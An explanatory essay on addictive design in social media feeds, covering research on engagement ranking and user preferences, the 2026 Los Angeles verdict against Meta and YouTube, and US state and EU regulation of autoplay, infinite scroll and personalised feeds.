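| Feed | Wanted clips | Unwanted clips | Minutes watched | Benefit to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
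| Original | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Better clips | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| More tempting clips | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Both changes lengthen sessions from six minutes to nine, so the company can't tell from minutes alone that one nearly doubled the benefit to the viewer and the other removed most of it. If the company keeps making the clips more tempting, sessions reach ten minutes when the clips hook her five times in six, and her visits are then worth nothing to her on balance. If the clips become any more tempting, she stops opening the app, and the company sees engagement rise steadily and then suddenly fall to zero.

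Temptation isn't always bad in this model, since clips that tempt people may also be more enjoyable. Watch time can be a poor measure of how much people benefit even when nobody acts on impulse. For example, a company could spread a bicycle repair guide over ten videos when one would do, and people would watch for longer but get less out of each minute.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the two kinds of feed apart. The company could add pauses where viewers must choose whether to continue. Most would continue on the better feed, but many would leave the more tempting one. The company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay, or check whether they open the app less often as their sessions get longer.

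The model rests on the assumption that the reflective self knows what is good for the user. That assumption is reasonable for someone who wants to be asleep by eleven, but less so for someone whose plans are always too strict. The model also leaves out habit formation, so it covers feeds that exploit an existing appetite but not feeds that create one. Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that exploiting an appetite and creating one can reinforce each other, because the extra clips a person watches tonight may make her want more tomorrow.

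### Posts that people engage with and posts that they want

Twitter is one of the few platforms for which researchers have compared the time people spend with what they say they want. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent longer on the site when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when it showed the newest first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked whether people also preferred the engagement-ranked tweets.

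In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One set was the top ten that the engagement ranking would have shown them, and the other was the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The participants saw all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see more like it.

Participants rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the newest-first feed. Among political tweets, they preferred the newest-first ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets that the ranking selected expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers angrier.

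The ranking got people to spend more time on Twitter but barely improved how well their feeds matched what they said they wanted, and for political tweets it made the match worse. This looks more like the tempting feed than the better one, but the evidence is inconclusive because Twitter measured the time spent by one group of people and a different group rated the tweets. The study also looked at each person's feed at a single moment, and its volunteers were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

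Milli and colleagues then reordered the same tweets by what each person said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained about as much hostility towards those opponents as the engagement ranking did. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might do better. A feed that matches people's considered wishes can still have other faults, such as never showing them a civil argument from the other side.

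### Using an app and wishing that nobody had it

A student might spend as long on Instagram as she planned and still wish it didn't exist. She joined because all her friends use it and she didn't want to miss party invitations. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how common this is by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers told the students that some of their answers could be carried out for real money, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

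The average answers from people who used the apps depended heavily on what everyone else would do:

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student deactivates | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student deactivates when researchers have asked other participants at the university to do so too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university deactivate, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

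Economists usually measure an app's value with something like the top row, where both apps look very valuable. They look harmful in the bottom row. An app can be both valuable and harmful to the same person. Suppose a student's social life is worth 10 to her if Instagram doesn't exist, 4 if everyone but her is on it, and 6 if she joins them. She gains 2 by joining, and a survey of how much people would have to be paid to quit would pick up that gain. But she is still 4 worse off than if Instagram didn't exist.

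*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary, reports that 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay to have everyone deactivate. The most common reason these users gave for staying was fear of missing out. Students valued navigation apps whether or not others used them, which suggests they weren't just expressing a general dislike of technology.

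Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without the app, compared with 57 per cent of Instagram users. Some people may like the idea of a month off for the whole campus but want TikTok back afterwards. Around half of those who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been unusually keen on a break.

This kind of trap can arise without weak will or manipulation. The telephone probably made life harder for people without one, though nobody designed it to. But such traps give companies a reason to make life worse for people who don't use their products. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the iPhone's green message bubbles, which identify people texting from Android phones. Someone may buy an iPhone to avoid the stigma, even if she thinks the phone itself is no better.

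### Whether heavy use is addiction

Economists can call something an addiction if it involves habit formation and self-control problems, even mild ones, but clinicians require more. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* lists the typical cluster of symptoms as trouble controlling use, cravings, withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. The standard American manual of mental disorders classifies gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but doesn't list social media addiction.

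How many people seem addicted depends heavily on the definition. In Allcott and colleagues' opening survey, 41 per cent of participants often or always had at least one experience associated with more severe addiction, such as losing sleep over their phone or trying and failing to use it less. Having one such experience is very different from having a cluster of symptoms. A student who often loses sleep messaging her boyfriend until two in the morning would count towards the 41 per cent.

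The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 American adults in two studies and concluded that Instagram users overestimate how addicted they are. In one study, which The Independent described, 380 users with an average age of 44 rated how addicted they felt, and the researchers assessed them for symptoms of addiction. Anderson and Wood think that most excessive use comes from habit, and that news reports encourage people to call it addiction. They also found that this label may do harm by making self-control harder and increasing feelings of guilt, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025).

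The Independent also reported the objection that people who regard constant phone-checking as normal may not recognise it as an impairment. If so, a questionnaire about symptoms would miss some of the problem, because it relies on what people notice about themselves. The finding also may not apply to teenagers, since the participants were adults.

Anderson and Wood's results are compatible with Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Most people who use Instagram more than they would like are probably not clinically addicted, but they may still spend half an hour a day more on it than they want to. The company could still be partly responsible if the cause is habit, since a feature such as automatic play could help to build that habit. A strong habit also isn't necessarily a craving. A man who opens Instagram whenever he waits for a lift may feel no urge to use it and hardly notice doing it.

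A survey that asks users whether they are addicted will partly measure how often they have heard the word on the news. It may therefore be better to judge a product by asking what people would choose, and to avoid the word "addiction" where possible.

### Choosing in advance

Allcott and colleagues propose a test along these lines in their 2026 brief. They call a feature addictive, rather than merely engaging, if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. A company could ask the woman who opens her video app at ten to decide each morning whether clips will play automatically that night, and hold her to the decision. If she and most other users turned automatic play off in the morning, but left it on when they could decide at night, the feature would count as addictive.

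Observing choices that people have to live with has some advantages over asking them whether they approve of their desires, which is the test Frankfurt's account would suggest. People are less likely to make such a choice carelessly than to answer a survey carelessly. The method also doesn't depend on a medical diagnosis or on what the designers intended, and it can single out one feature of an app that people otherwise like.

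A morning choice to turn off automatic play works less well for people who don't foresee their own behaviour. Someone who expects to stop after fifteen minutes sees no need to turn it off, even if she ends up staying up late. Allcott and colleagues estimate that their participants underestimated their own temptation by about a quarter. The result also depends on how easy the choice is to make. Nearly nine in ten people set limits when the researchers guided them through the process, but only about one in twenty of those who took the opening survey already used an app to limit their phone use. A company could therefore hide the morning choice in a menu and cite low use as evidence that hardly anyone wanted it.

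People may also regret a binding limit, as a woman might if she has allowed herself only fifteen minutes and her sister goes into labour and posts updates from the hospital. Most limits built into phones let people override them immediately. Allcott and colleagues are studying whether a short delay before an override would help, since the urge for another clip may pass in two minutes, but the wish for news of the baby will not.

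Teenagers are a harder case because, as Allcott and colleagues suggest, they may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and so may show little interest in limiting it. If a fourteen-year-old chose in the morning to keep every feature on, that would be weak evidence that the features were harmless.

The test also can't detect the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe. A student who fears missing out will sincerely choose Instagram in advance, because her choice affects only her own account. Someone would have to ask her about everyone's accounts at once to learn that she would rather nobody had Instagram.

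It would also miss a company that had changed what people want to want. The man who is proud of his daily word game would happily commit in January to playing every night in February.

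## The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

A six-year-old's choice to leave every feature on is hardly evidence that the features are harmless, and even a fourteen-year-old's is weak evidence. A plaintiff known in court as K.G.M. testified that she began using social media at about six, according to MyNewsLA's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). She was 20 when a Los Angeles jury heard her case against Meta and Google's YouTube in early 2026, one of three test cases for thousands of similar lawsuits.

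K.G.M. claimed that she became addicted to social media as a child and that the addiction caused psychological injuries, including depression and anxiety. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which gives users a feed that never runs out. They argued that features like autoplay could lead people to use the platforms longer and less intentionally. YouTube's lawyers said that she had also attacked likes, notifications and curated feeds. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, but both settled before the trial.

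Her lawyers had a legal reason to say little about the videos themselves. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. *Design on Trial* (Rossini, 2026) explains that a lawsuit about a platform's design might avoid that shield. The company, rather than its users, decides whether the next video starts by itself.

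### What the jurors decided

The jurors answered the same seven questions about each company. These are the questions in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), slightly simplified:

1. Was the company negligent in designing or operating the platform?
2. Was its negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did it know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
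4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
5. Did it fail to warn them adequately?
6. Would a reasonable company in its position have warned them, or told them how to use the platform safely?
7. Was its failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

On 25 March 2026, the ninth day of deliberations, the jury answered yes to all seven questions about both companies. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question, Good Morning America reported. A civil verdict in California requires nine.

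The jury set K.G.M.'s own damages at $3 million and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. It also found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", so it could add punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) gives the punitive sums, which followed the same split:

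| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for K.G.M. | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

Meta took in $201 billion in 2025, so its share of the damages equals about eleven minutes of revenue. The amount matters mainly as a guide to what thousands of other plaintiffs might win.

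The finding of malice required stronger proof than the rest of the verdict. Jurors could find a company negligent because of what it should have known, but the court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* (2026) required "clear and convincing evidence" of malice, oppression or fraud. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, both testified. YouTube's lawyers later argued that there was no evidence the company actually believed it was harming young people and carried on regardless, but the judge let the award stand.

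### Careless design and manipulative influence

Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take to avoid foreseeable harm. A company can be negligent without manipulating anyone, for example by selling a heater that tips over easily. The jurors in Los Angeles had to decide whether Meta had been careless and whether its carelessness had hurt K.G.M. They didn't have to decide whether Instagram had bypassed her reason, or whether she approved of her own desire to keep scrolling.

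So a company can manipulate someone without being liable for negligence. Suppose the girl who saw an advertisement for slimming tea after deleting her photograph drinks one cup, dislikes it and throws the rest away. The tea company manipulated her according to all the main accounts of manipulation, but she has no injury that would support a negligence lawsuit.

A company can also be negligent without manipulating anyone, at least if manipulation has to be hidden. Suppose a video app clearly warned teenagers that many users come to crave it and lose sleep. The warning might defeat a claim that the company failed to warn them, but a jury could still find that the company designed the app carelessly.

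The question about whether users would realise the danger comes closest to the idea of hidden influence, but it is a different question. A teenager might know how autoplay works without knowing that it could harm her, or know that the app is bad for her without knowing how it chooses the clips. The finding of malice concerns the companies' state of mind, as do theories on which manipulation must be intentional. But the dispute over malice was about whether the companies knowingly disregarded a risk of harm, which they could have done without intending to influence anybody's choices in a particular way.

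Negligence is easier to apply than most definitions of manipulation, because jurors can agree that a product hurt someone without agreeing on what manipulation is. But a negligence verdict is less useful to an engineer who wants to know what to change. The jury found Meta negligent "in the design or operation of Instagram", which could refer to autoplay, notifications, the ranking or all of them together. Different jurors may have had different features in mind.

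### Whether the apps caused the harm

Meta's main argument about causation is that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Meta is surely right about the complexity, and giving up Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks barely improves the average adult's well-being.

But a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only one, and the jurors weren't assessing an average teenager. An app could have almost no effect on most people and still seriously harm a few. The jurors also didn't have to decide whether social media addiction is a sound diagnosis, because the word "addiction" doesn't appear in any of the seven questions.

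A single case has no control group, so nobody can observe how K.G.M. would have fared if she had never opened Instagram, just as nobody can observe what a user's tastes would have been without a recommender. The jurors had to estimate this from testimony. They needed only to think it more likely than not that the companies had contributed substantially to her harm, and two of them weren't convinced. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about what these apps do to teenagers in general, though it is better evidence that other juries could reach the same conclusion about other plaintiffs.

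### Design, content and free speech

Both companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused on 9 June, as Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her response to their Section 230 argument. Kuhl found substantial evidence that Meta's design had caused K.G.M.'s harms "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She wrote that YouTube had used features that would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction", whatever the videos contained.

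Content probably made some difference, since autoplay wouldn't keep many people awake if every video were boring. But autoplay can still be one cause of a sleepless night, even if it has that effect only when there is something worth watching.

Ranking is harder to separate from content than autoplay is. Autoplay works the same way for a cello lesson and a street fight, whereas ranking means choosing between them. If a feed showed a girl forty dieting videos in a row, holding the company liable for the order would come close to holding it liable for the videos. Since the jury didn't identify the features it blamed, an appeals court might accept Kuhl's reasoning about autoplay and still worry that jurors had relied on something Section 230 protects.

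YouTube also relied on the First Amendment, arguing that K.G.M.'s attack on likes, notifications and curated feeds targeted both its own expression and the user speech it enabled. Kuhl rejected this too. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube followed on 13 July, with full arguments to come later. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), YouTube had also argued throughout the trial that it isn't a social media platform.

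Meta had meanwhile tried to use Section 230 to stop a group of federal cases before trial. In August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, decided that it had no jurisdiction over the appeal at that stage. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the reason was that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued. The ruling left open whether the defence would succeed against claims about design.

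### A $17 billion settlement and no second verdict

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) describes the New Mexico lawsuit as a consumer-protection case about Meta's failure to protect children from exploitation on its platforms. Because the case was partly about this different danger, it adds little to the evidence on craving.

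A federal trial in Oakland involved claims closer to K.G.M.'s. The plaintiff states accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public. The trial opened in August, and Mosseri had begun testifying when Meta agreed to settle. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the deal covered claims by 47 states. It would cost Meta about a month's revenue at the 2025 rate. Under the proposed terms, Meta would set a hard cap on children's daily time, add pauses, stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays, and limit features such as "like" counts.

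The second Los Angeles test trial, against Meta and Snap over features such as endless scrolling, also ended early. Jury selection began in late October. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that Meta settled during jury selection. The following Monday, Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Snap had settled with two plaintiffs, which ended the trial.

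Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and fear of bad publicity, so these deals don't show that the claims were true. Because of them, no second Los Angeles jury tested the case against addictive design. But the settlement with the states may change the apps more than K.G.M.'s verdict did, because unlike the verdict, it specifies features.

### Feeds that California calls addictive

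Lawmakers in California have taken another approach that doesn't require anyone to prove an injury. Senate Bill 976, passed in 2024, applies to feeds of media that users generate or share. It defines a feed as "addictive" if it recommends, selects or prioritises items using information the user provided or information otherwise associated with the user or their device. A company may not knowingly give a minor an addictive feed without a parent's consent. It must also let parents limit the child's time on the feed, with a default limit of one hour a day.

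The *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists several exceptions. For example, a feed can show posts from a creator the user has expressly asked to see, or the next video in a creator's existing series if it doesn't play automatically. Under the second exception, a feed could show a fifteen-year-old part two of a bicycle repair guide.

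The industry group NetChoice challenged the law first. In 2024 the federal district court let the feed rules stand but blocked default limits on children's access and notifications at certain hours. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit largely agreed about the feeds, but also blocked a rule that let parents turn off like counts. According to EPIC, a privacy group that supports the law, the appeals court thought the state could instead encourage websites to offer voluntary filters. Meta later agreed in its settlement to limit both notifications and like counts, including some limits the state couldn't impose by statute.

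Meta, Google and TikTok then sued separately, arguing that their feeds were their own speech. Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules on 5 August 2026. He accepted that a company expresses a view when it bans hate speech or nudity, because people at the company have judged that material to be bad. But the software can show someone cat videos without anyone at the company deciding that cats are good. Davila concluded that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", not a message from the company.

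An editor who fills a magazine with whatever she thinks her readers will enjoy still has First Amendment protection, so it isn't obvious that a company should lose it by making the same guess with software. Davila answered that the algorithm chooses without any understanding of the content, whereas an editor has presumably read the articles. The Supreme Court expressly left this question open in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024. Davila also noted that his ruling was preliminary and that further evidence could change the result.

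The companies and some civil-liberties groups also object to the law's effect on children who use the feeds. According to MediaPost, Meta argued that a teenager would have to search for "local scholarships" each time she logged in, and that feeds would fill up with whatever the majority liked. EFF, a digital-rights group, objects that the law makes it harder for minors to communicate and to find what others have said. Davila replied that minors can still search for anything they want. Being able to search helps a teenager who knows what she is looking for, but it doesn't help her discover a new interest, such as the cello.

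For now, California can enforce the feed rules. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend them while the companies appealed, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend them. From January 2027, companies must also follow state regulations on working out which users are minors.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also passed in 2024, defines an addictive feed in almost the same words and requires a parent's consent too. It bans notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees, a rule similar to the one the court blocked in California. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published a draft in September 2025. New York and other states also filed a brief before Davila supporting California's law.

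### Prediction under the name of addiction

California's lawyers have described personalised feeds as both passive and addictive, which seems contradictory because a passive feed wouldn't create cravings. To answer the free-speech claim, they argued that a feed simply passes on what it receives. But MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reported that in October Attorney General Rob Bonta told the Ninth Circuit that such feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children".

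Both claims can be true. Davila was deciding whether a feed conveys a message, and a cigarette can be addictive without conveying one. But the mirror comparison is misleading, because a feed can help produce the interests it later reflects. Once the software in the thirty-day example had given a user a taste for genre B, its maker could truthfully say it was showing her what she liked. A feed also reflects only what people do. The Ninth Circuit described some feeds as reflecting "users' revealed preferences", which don't include wishes that people fail to act on, such as wanting to be asleep by eleven.

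The statutory definition covers prediction from personal data, whether or not any craving results. Here is how it compares with negligence for four products that a fifteen-year-old might use:

| Product and its effect | "Addictive feed" in California? | Possible negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| A feed learns that she likes climbing, and she watches three videos and leaves | Yes | No, because she isn't harmed |
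| A feed learns that she watches longest when tired, and she comes to crave it and becomes ill from lack of sleep | Yes | Yes |
| An app shows the newest posts from creators she chose, with constant notifications, and she becomes ill from checking it all night | Probably not, because she asked for those creators | Yes |
| A word game praises her for playing every day, and she becomes ill from playing all night | No, because it isn't a feed of users' posts | Yes |

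Lawmakers may have good reasons to use a definition that fits craving so loosely. Whether a feed uses personal data is much easier to check than whether it has given a child a craving, and the definition lets the state act before anyone is ill. Twitter's own experiments also give some evidence that personalised ranking increases use. Parents who think a feed is harmless can consent to it.

The drawback is that the definition doesn't distinguish better feeds from more tempting ones. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets in people's feeds by what those people said they wanted to see, they were using information that the users had provided. A company offering teenagers such a feed would probably still need their parents' consent, just as it would if it ranked posts by how long they would keep a child awake. The law therefore gives companies a reason to stop personalising children's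 feeds, but little reason to personalise them in a way the children would endorse.

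## The European Union's rules on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to find and reduce risks in their own designs. A regulator doesn't have to prove that a platform injured a particular person, as K.G.M. had to in Los Angeles. The European Commission, which enforces the act against these platforms, preliminarily found on 6 February 2026 that TikTok had broken it.

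### TikTok and the urge to keep scrolling

*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. The European Commission said that TikTok constantly "rewards" people with new content, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and puts them into "autopilot mode". It cited research suggesting that this may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control. The Commission had also examined TikTok's internal data and interviewed experts, but by early March it hadn't published the findings themselves, so outsiders couldn't judge how strong the evidence was.

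Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) links the European Commission's case against TikTok to two duties that apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, where TikTok has 170 million. Every year, such a platform must assess the risks its design creates, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The Commission thinks TikTok did neither properly.

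On the first duty, the Commission accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. These are better signs than total minutes, which are the same for a fifteen-year-old who watches for two hours on a Saturday afternoon and one who watches from midnight until two on a school night. But they don't prove compulsive use, since someone might open the app forty times a day to answer her friends. An EU spokesperson has also claimed that TikTok is by far the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds. That could be because its design keeps them awake or because teenagers like it at any hour.

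On the second duty, the Commission objected that TikTok's screen-time tools are easy to dismiss and that its parental controls require time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks (including at night) and adapting the recommender.

TikTok called the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk Under the DSA*, reports that the company could be fined up to 6 per cent of the global turnover of its parent, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok had already objected to the word "addictive" when the Commission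 consulted on a separate law. According to *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, it preferred "persuasive design", and argued that the science of digital addiction is still evolving and that screen time alone is a poor proxy for harm. TikTok is right about screen time, but the Commission complained that the company had ignored more specific measures.

The case was still unresolved in mid-November. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes two further sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, one in July about protecting minors and one on 6 November about "rabbit holes". The November findings concern a feed that recommends more and more sad videos, or videos about body image, to someone who shows interest in them. This is a different problem from craving, because a girl could watch for only as long as she meant to and still come away feeling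 worse about her body.

The Commission has targeted Meta as well as TikTok. In July, it accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to get people hooked and demanded that the company disable features such as infinite scrolling, according to the Associated Press's *Facebook and Instagram ordered to dismantle design features EU calls addictive for users* (2026).

### A ban on tricks and a switch for autoplay

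Under the Digital Services Act, each large platform assesses its own risks, which leaves room for years of argument about which features are acceptable. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that meaningful reform will require binding design rules. The Commission had proposed such rules a few days earlier, on 11 November.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would also add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and several other practices. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, could still amend or reject it. Unlike the systemic-risk rules in the TikTok case, the act would cover businesses of any size that deal with consumers, including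 the makers of a small word game.

Article 10 of the proposal prohibits online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the wording comes from the Digital Services Act, where it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that other EU laws cover. An annex lists designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) counts ten in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work*, including fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A banner falsely claiming that a clip will disappear in sixty seconds would probably break the general rule even if the annex doesn't list it.

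Article 17 of the draft covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. A company could keep all of these features and, for the most part, would only have to let people turn them off. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the draft, also lists notifications unrelated to the user's own activity.

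In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) list a separate article that bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new rules, so a company couldn't comply by hiding the switch deep in its menus. The Commission could update Article 17 without a new law.

Both articles rely on a change in what counts as a consumer's decision. Consumer law protects "transactional decisions", and the proposal states that these include continuing to use a service, though most people would take the term to mean decisions about buying things. If the woman who watches clips until 11:40 chooses to watch another, the law would protect that choice much as it protects her choice to buy a kettle. The change may be less useful against a craving that takes six weeks to develop, since none of the several thousand clips she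 watches in that time need involve an unfair decision.

### Why the two articles differ

The simplest reason to ban fake notifications and allow autoplay is that only autoplay has honest uses. A notification about a message that doesn't exist is useless to anyone who knows it is fake, but someone with flour on their hands may be glad when the second half of a baking video starts by itself. A ban on autoplay would take it away from that person as well as from people who can't stop watching.

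The division also fits the view of Susser and colleagues that manipulation has to be hidden, since someone who can see a switch marked "autoplay" knows what the feature does and can refuse it. On the other accounts of manipulation, the switch matters much less. Klenk would still ask whether the company cares whether the viewer has any reason to watch, and providing a switch doesn't show that it does.

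Some scholars reject the division. *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs* treats addictive designs as a particularly worrying kind of dark pattern, because they systematically capture people's attention to create compulsive engagement. If that's right, the features in Article 17 belong under Article 10. This seems too broad to me for autoplay in general, since a feature can hold someone's attention without tricking or pressuring them. But a particular version of autoplay might well do both, for example if a company tests two hundred ways of starting the next clip and keeps the one that gives people the least chance to leave.

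The proposal may already cover such a case twice, under Article 17 and under the general bans in Article 10. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), asks whether some Article 17 features could be unlawful under the general bans even when people can turn them off. She wants lawmakers to make sure that companies can't use an off switch to defend manipulation. How lawmakers settle this could matter more than the list of features. If Article 10 applies despite the switch, a regulator could require the company to change its autoplay for everyone. Otherwise, the company can leave autoplay as it is until people find the setting.

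### The rejected alternative of switching features off

The Commission considered a stronger rule that would have required companies to disable attention-maximising features by default for everybody. People who wanted autoplay could then turn it on. In early 2025, the head of the Commission's consumer law unit called turning off addictive features "a real possibility", according to a campaign group's account on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website. The Commission later rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

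The worry about business models is awkward for companies that say people want these features. If autoplay were off by default and nearly everyone wanted it, nearly everyone would turn it on, and the companies would lose little. A large loss would suggest that much of the viewing depends on autoplay running without people having chosen it, but wouldn't prove it, because people also fail to turn on features they would like.

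Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that people enjoy engaging services, but argues that this is little evidence of whether they want companies to keep testing ways to hold them online for longer than they intended. She points out that 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted such features to be opt-in. This figure isn't a good estimate of what Europeans think, because respondents chose to take part and it leaves out those who opposed any action.

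Her main complaint is that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies create, test and profit from. The Commission made a similar point in February, when it criticised TikTok for relying on tools that people can easily dismiss. The two positions are partly compatible, because the February findings concern one of the largest platforms in Europe, which would have to obey both laws, while Article 17 sets a minimum for everyone. A switch that stays off is also better than a reminder that the viewer swipes away every night, though the viewer still has to find the switch and use it.

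The default matters more when fewer people change it. Suppose people treat autoplay much as they treated time limits in Allcott and colleagues' study, where few limited their use unprompted but most did with guidance. In this example, 600 of a thousand users resent autoplay and 400 like it. One in twenty will change the setting unprompted, and nine in ten will choose the setting they prefer if the app asks.

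| | App never asks | App asks everyone once |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay starts on | 570 have it and resent it | 60 have it and resent it |
| Autoplay starts off | 380 lack it and would like it | 40 lack it and would like it |

With these invented numbers, asking people helps far more than changing the default. The default still matters because the company has no reason to mention the switch if autoplay starts on, but will want to ask everybody, possibly late at night, if it starts off.

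That could become as tiresome as cookie banners, which Domínguez de Olazábal fears in either case. She expects companies to make the controls confusing, users to get frustrated, and somebody to propose weakening the rules in the name of simplification. The blacklist might prevent the worst nagging, since it covers repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. It would be sensible to also require one clear question, asked when the user first opens the app, not in the middle of a clip.

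Economic estimates aren't enough to decide which default to choose. According to 张, the impact assessment puts the benefits at €13.7 billion a year, including the time people lose to unfair practices, and continuing compliance costs at about €678 million a year. These figures cover the proposed rules as a whole, not just Article 17. An estimate of lost time also has to separate the minutes people regret from the minutes they enjoy, and a company's viewing records don't distinguish the two.

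### Whether the category makes sense

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, thinks Article 17 goes too far. ITIF (2026) calls addictive design a "made-up category". It argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that the proposal confuses addiction with attention. It also asks whether books and television would count as addictive under a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use.

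ITIF is right that clinicians haven't settled whether heavy social media use is an addiction, and researchers outside the companies have seldom been able to test one feature at a time. But an off switch is justified even without a diagnosis, because a person who wants to stop watching at eleven has a good enough reason to want one whether or not she is addicted. The lack of evidence is a stronger objection to banning autoplay outright, or to calling everyone who uses it an addict.

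The comparison with books is harder to dismiss. A thriller that ends every chapter on a cliffhanger encourages people to read until two in the morning, and its author may well have intended that. The proposal avoids absurd results mainly by naming specific features, such as autoplay, that a paperback doesn't have. A television streaming service might have to offer a switch for autoplay, which seems reasonable, since people binge on television against their own wishes too. Regulators will have more difficulty with features that nobody has listed yet, because they will have to decide what "excessive" means.

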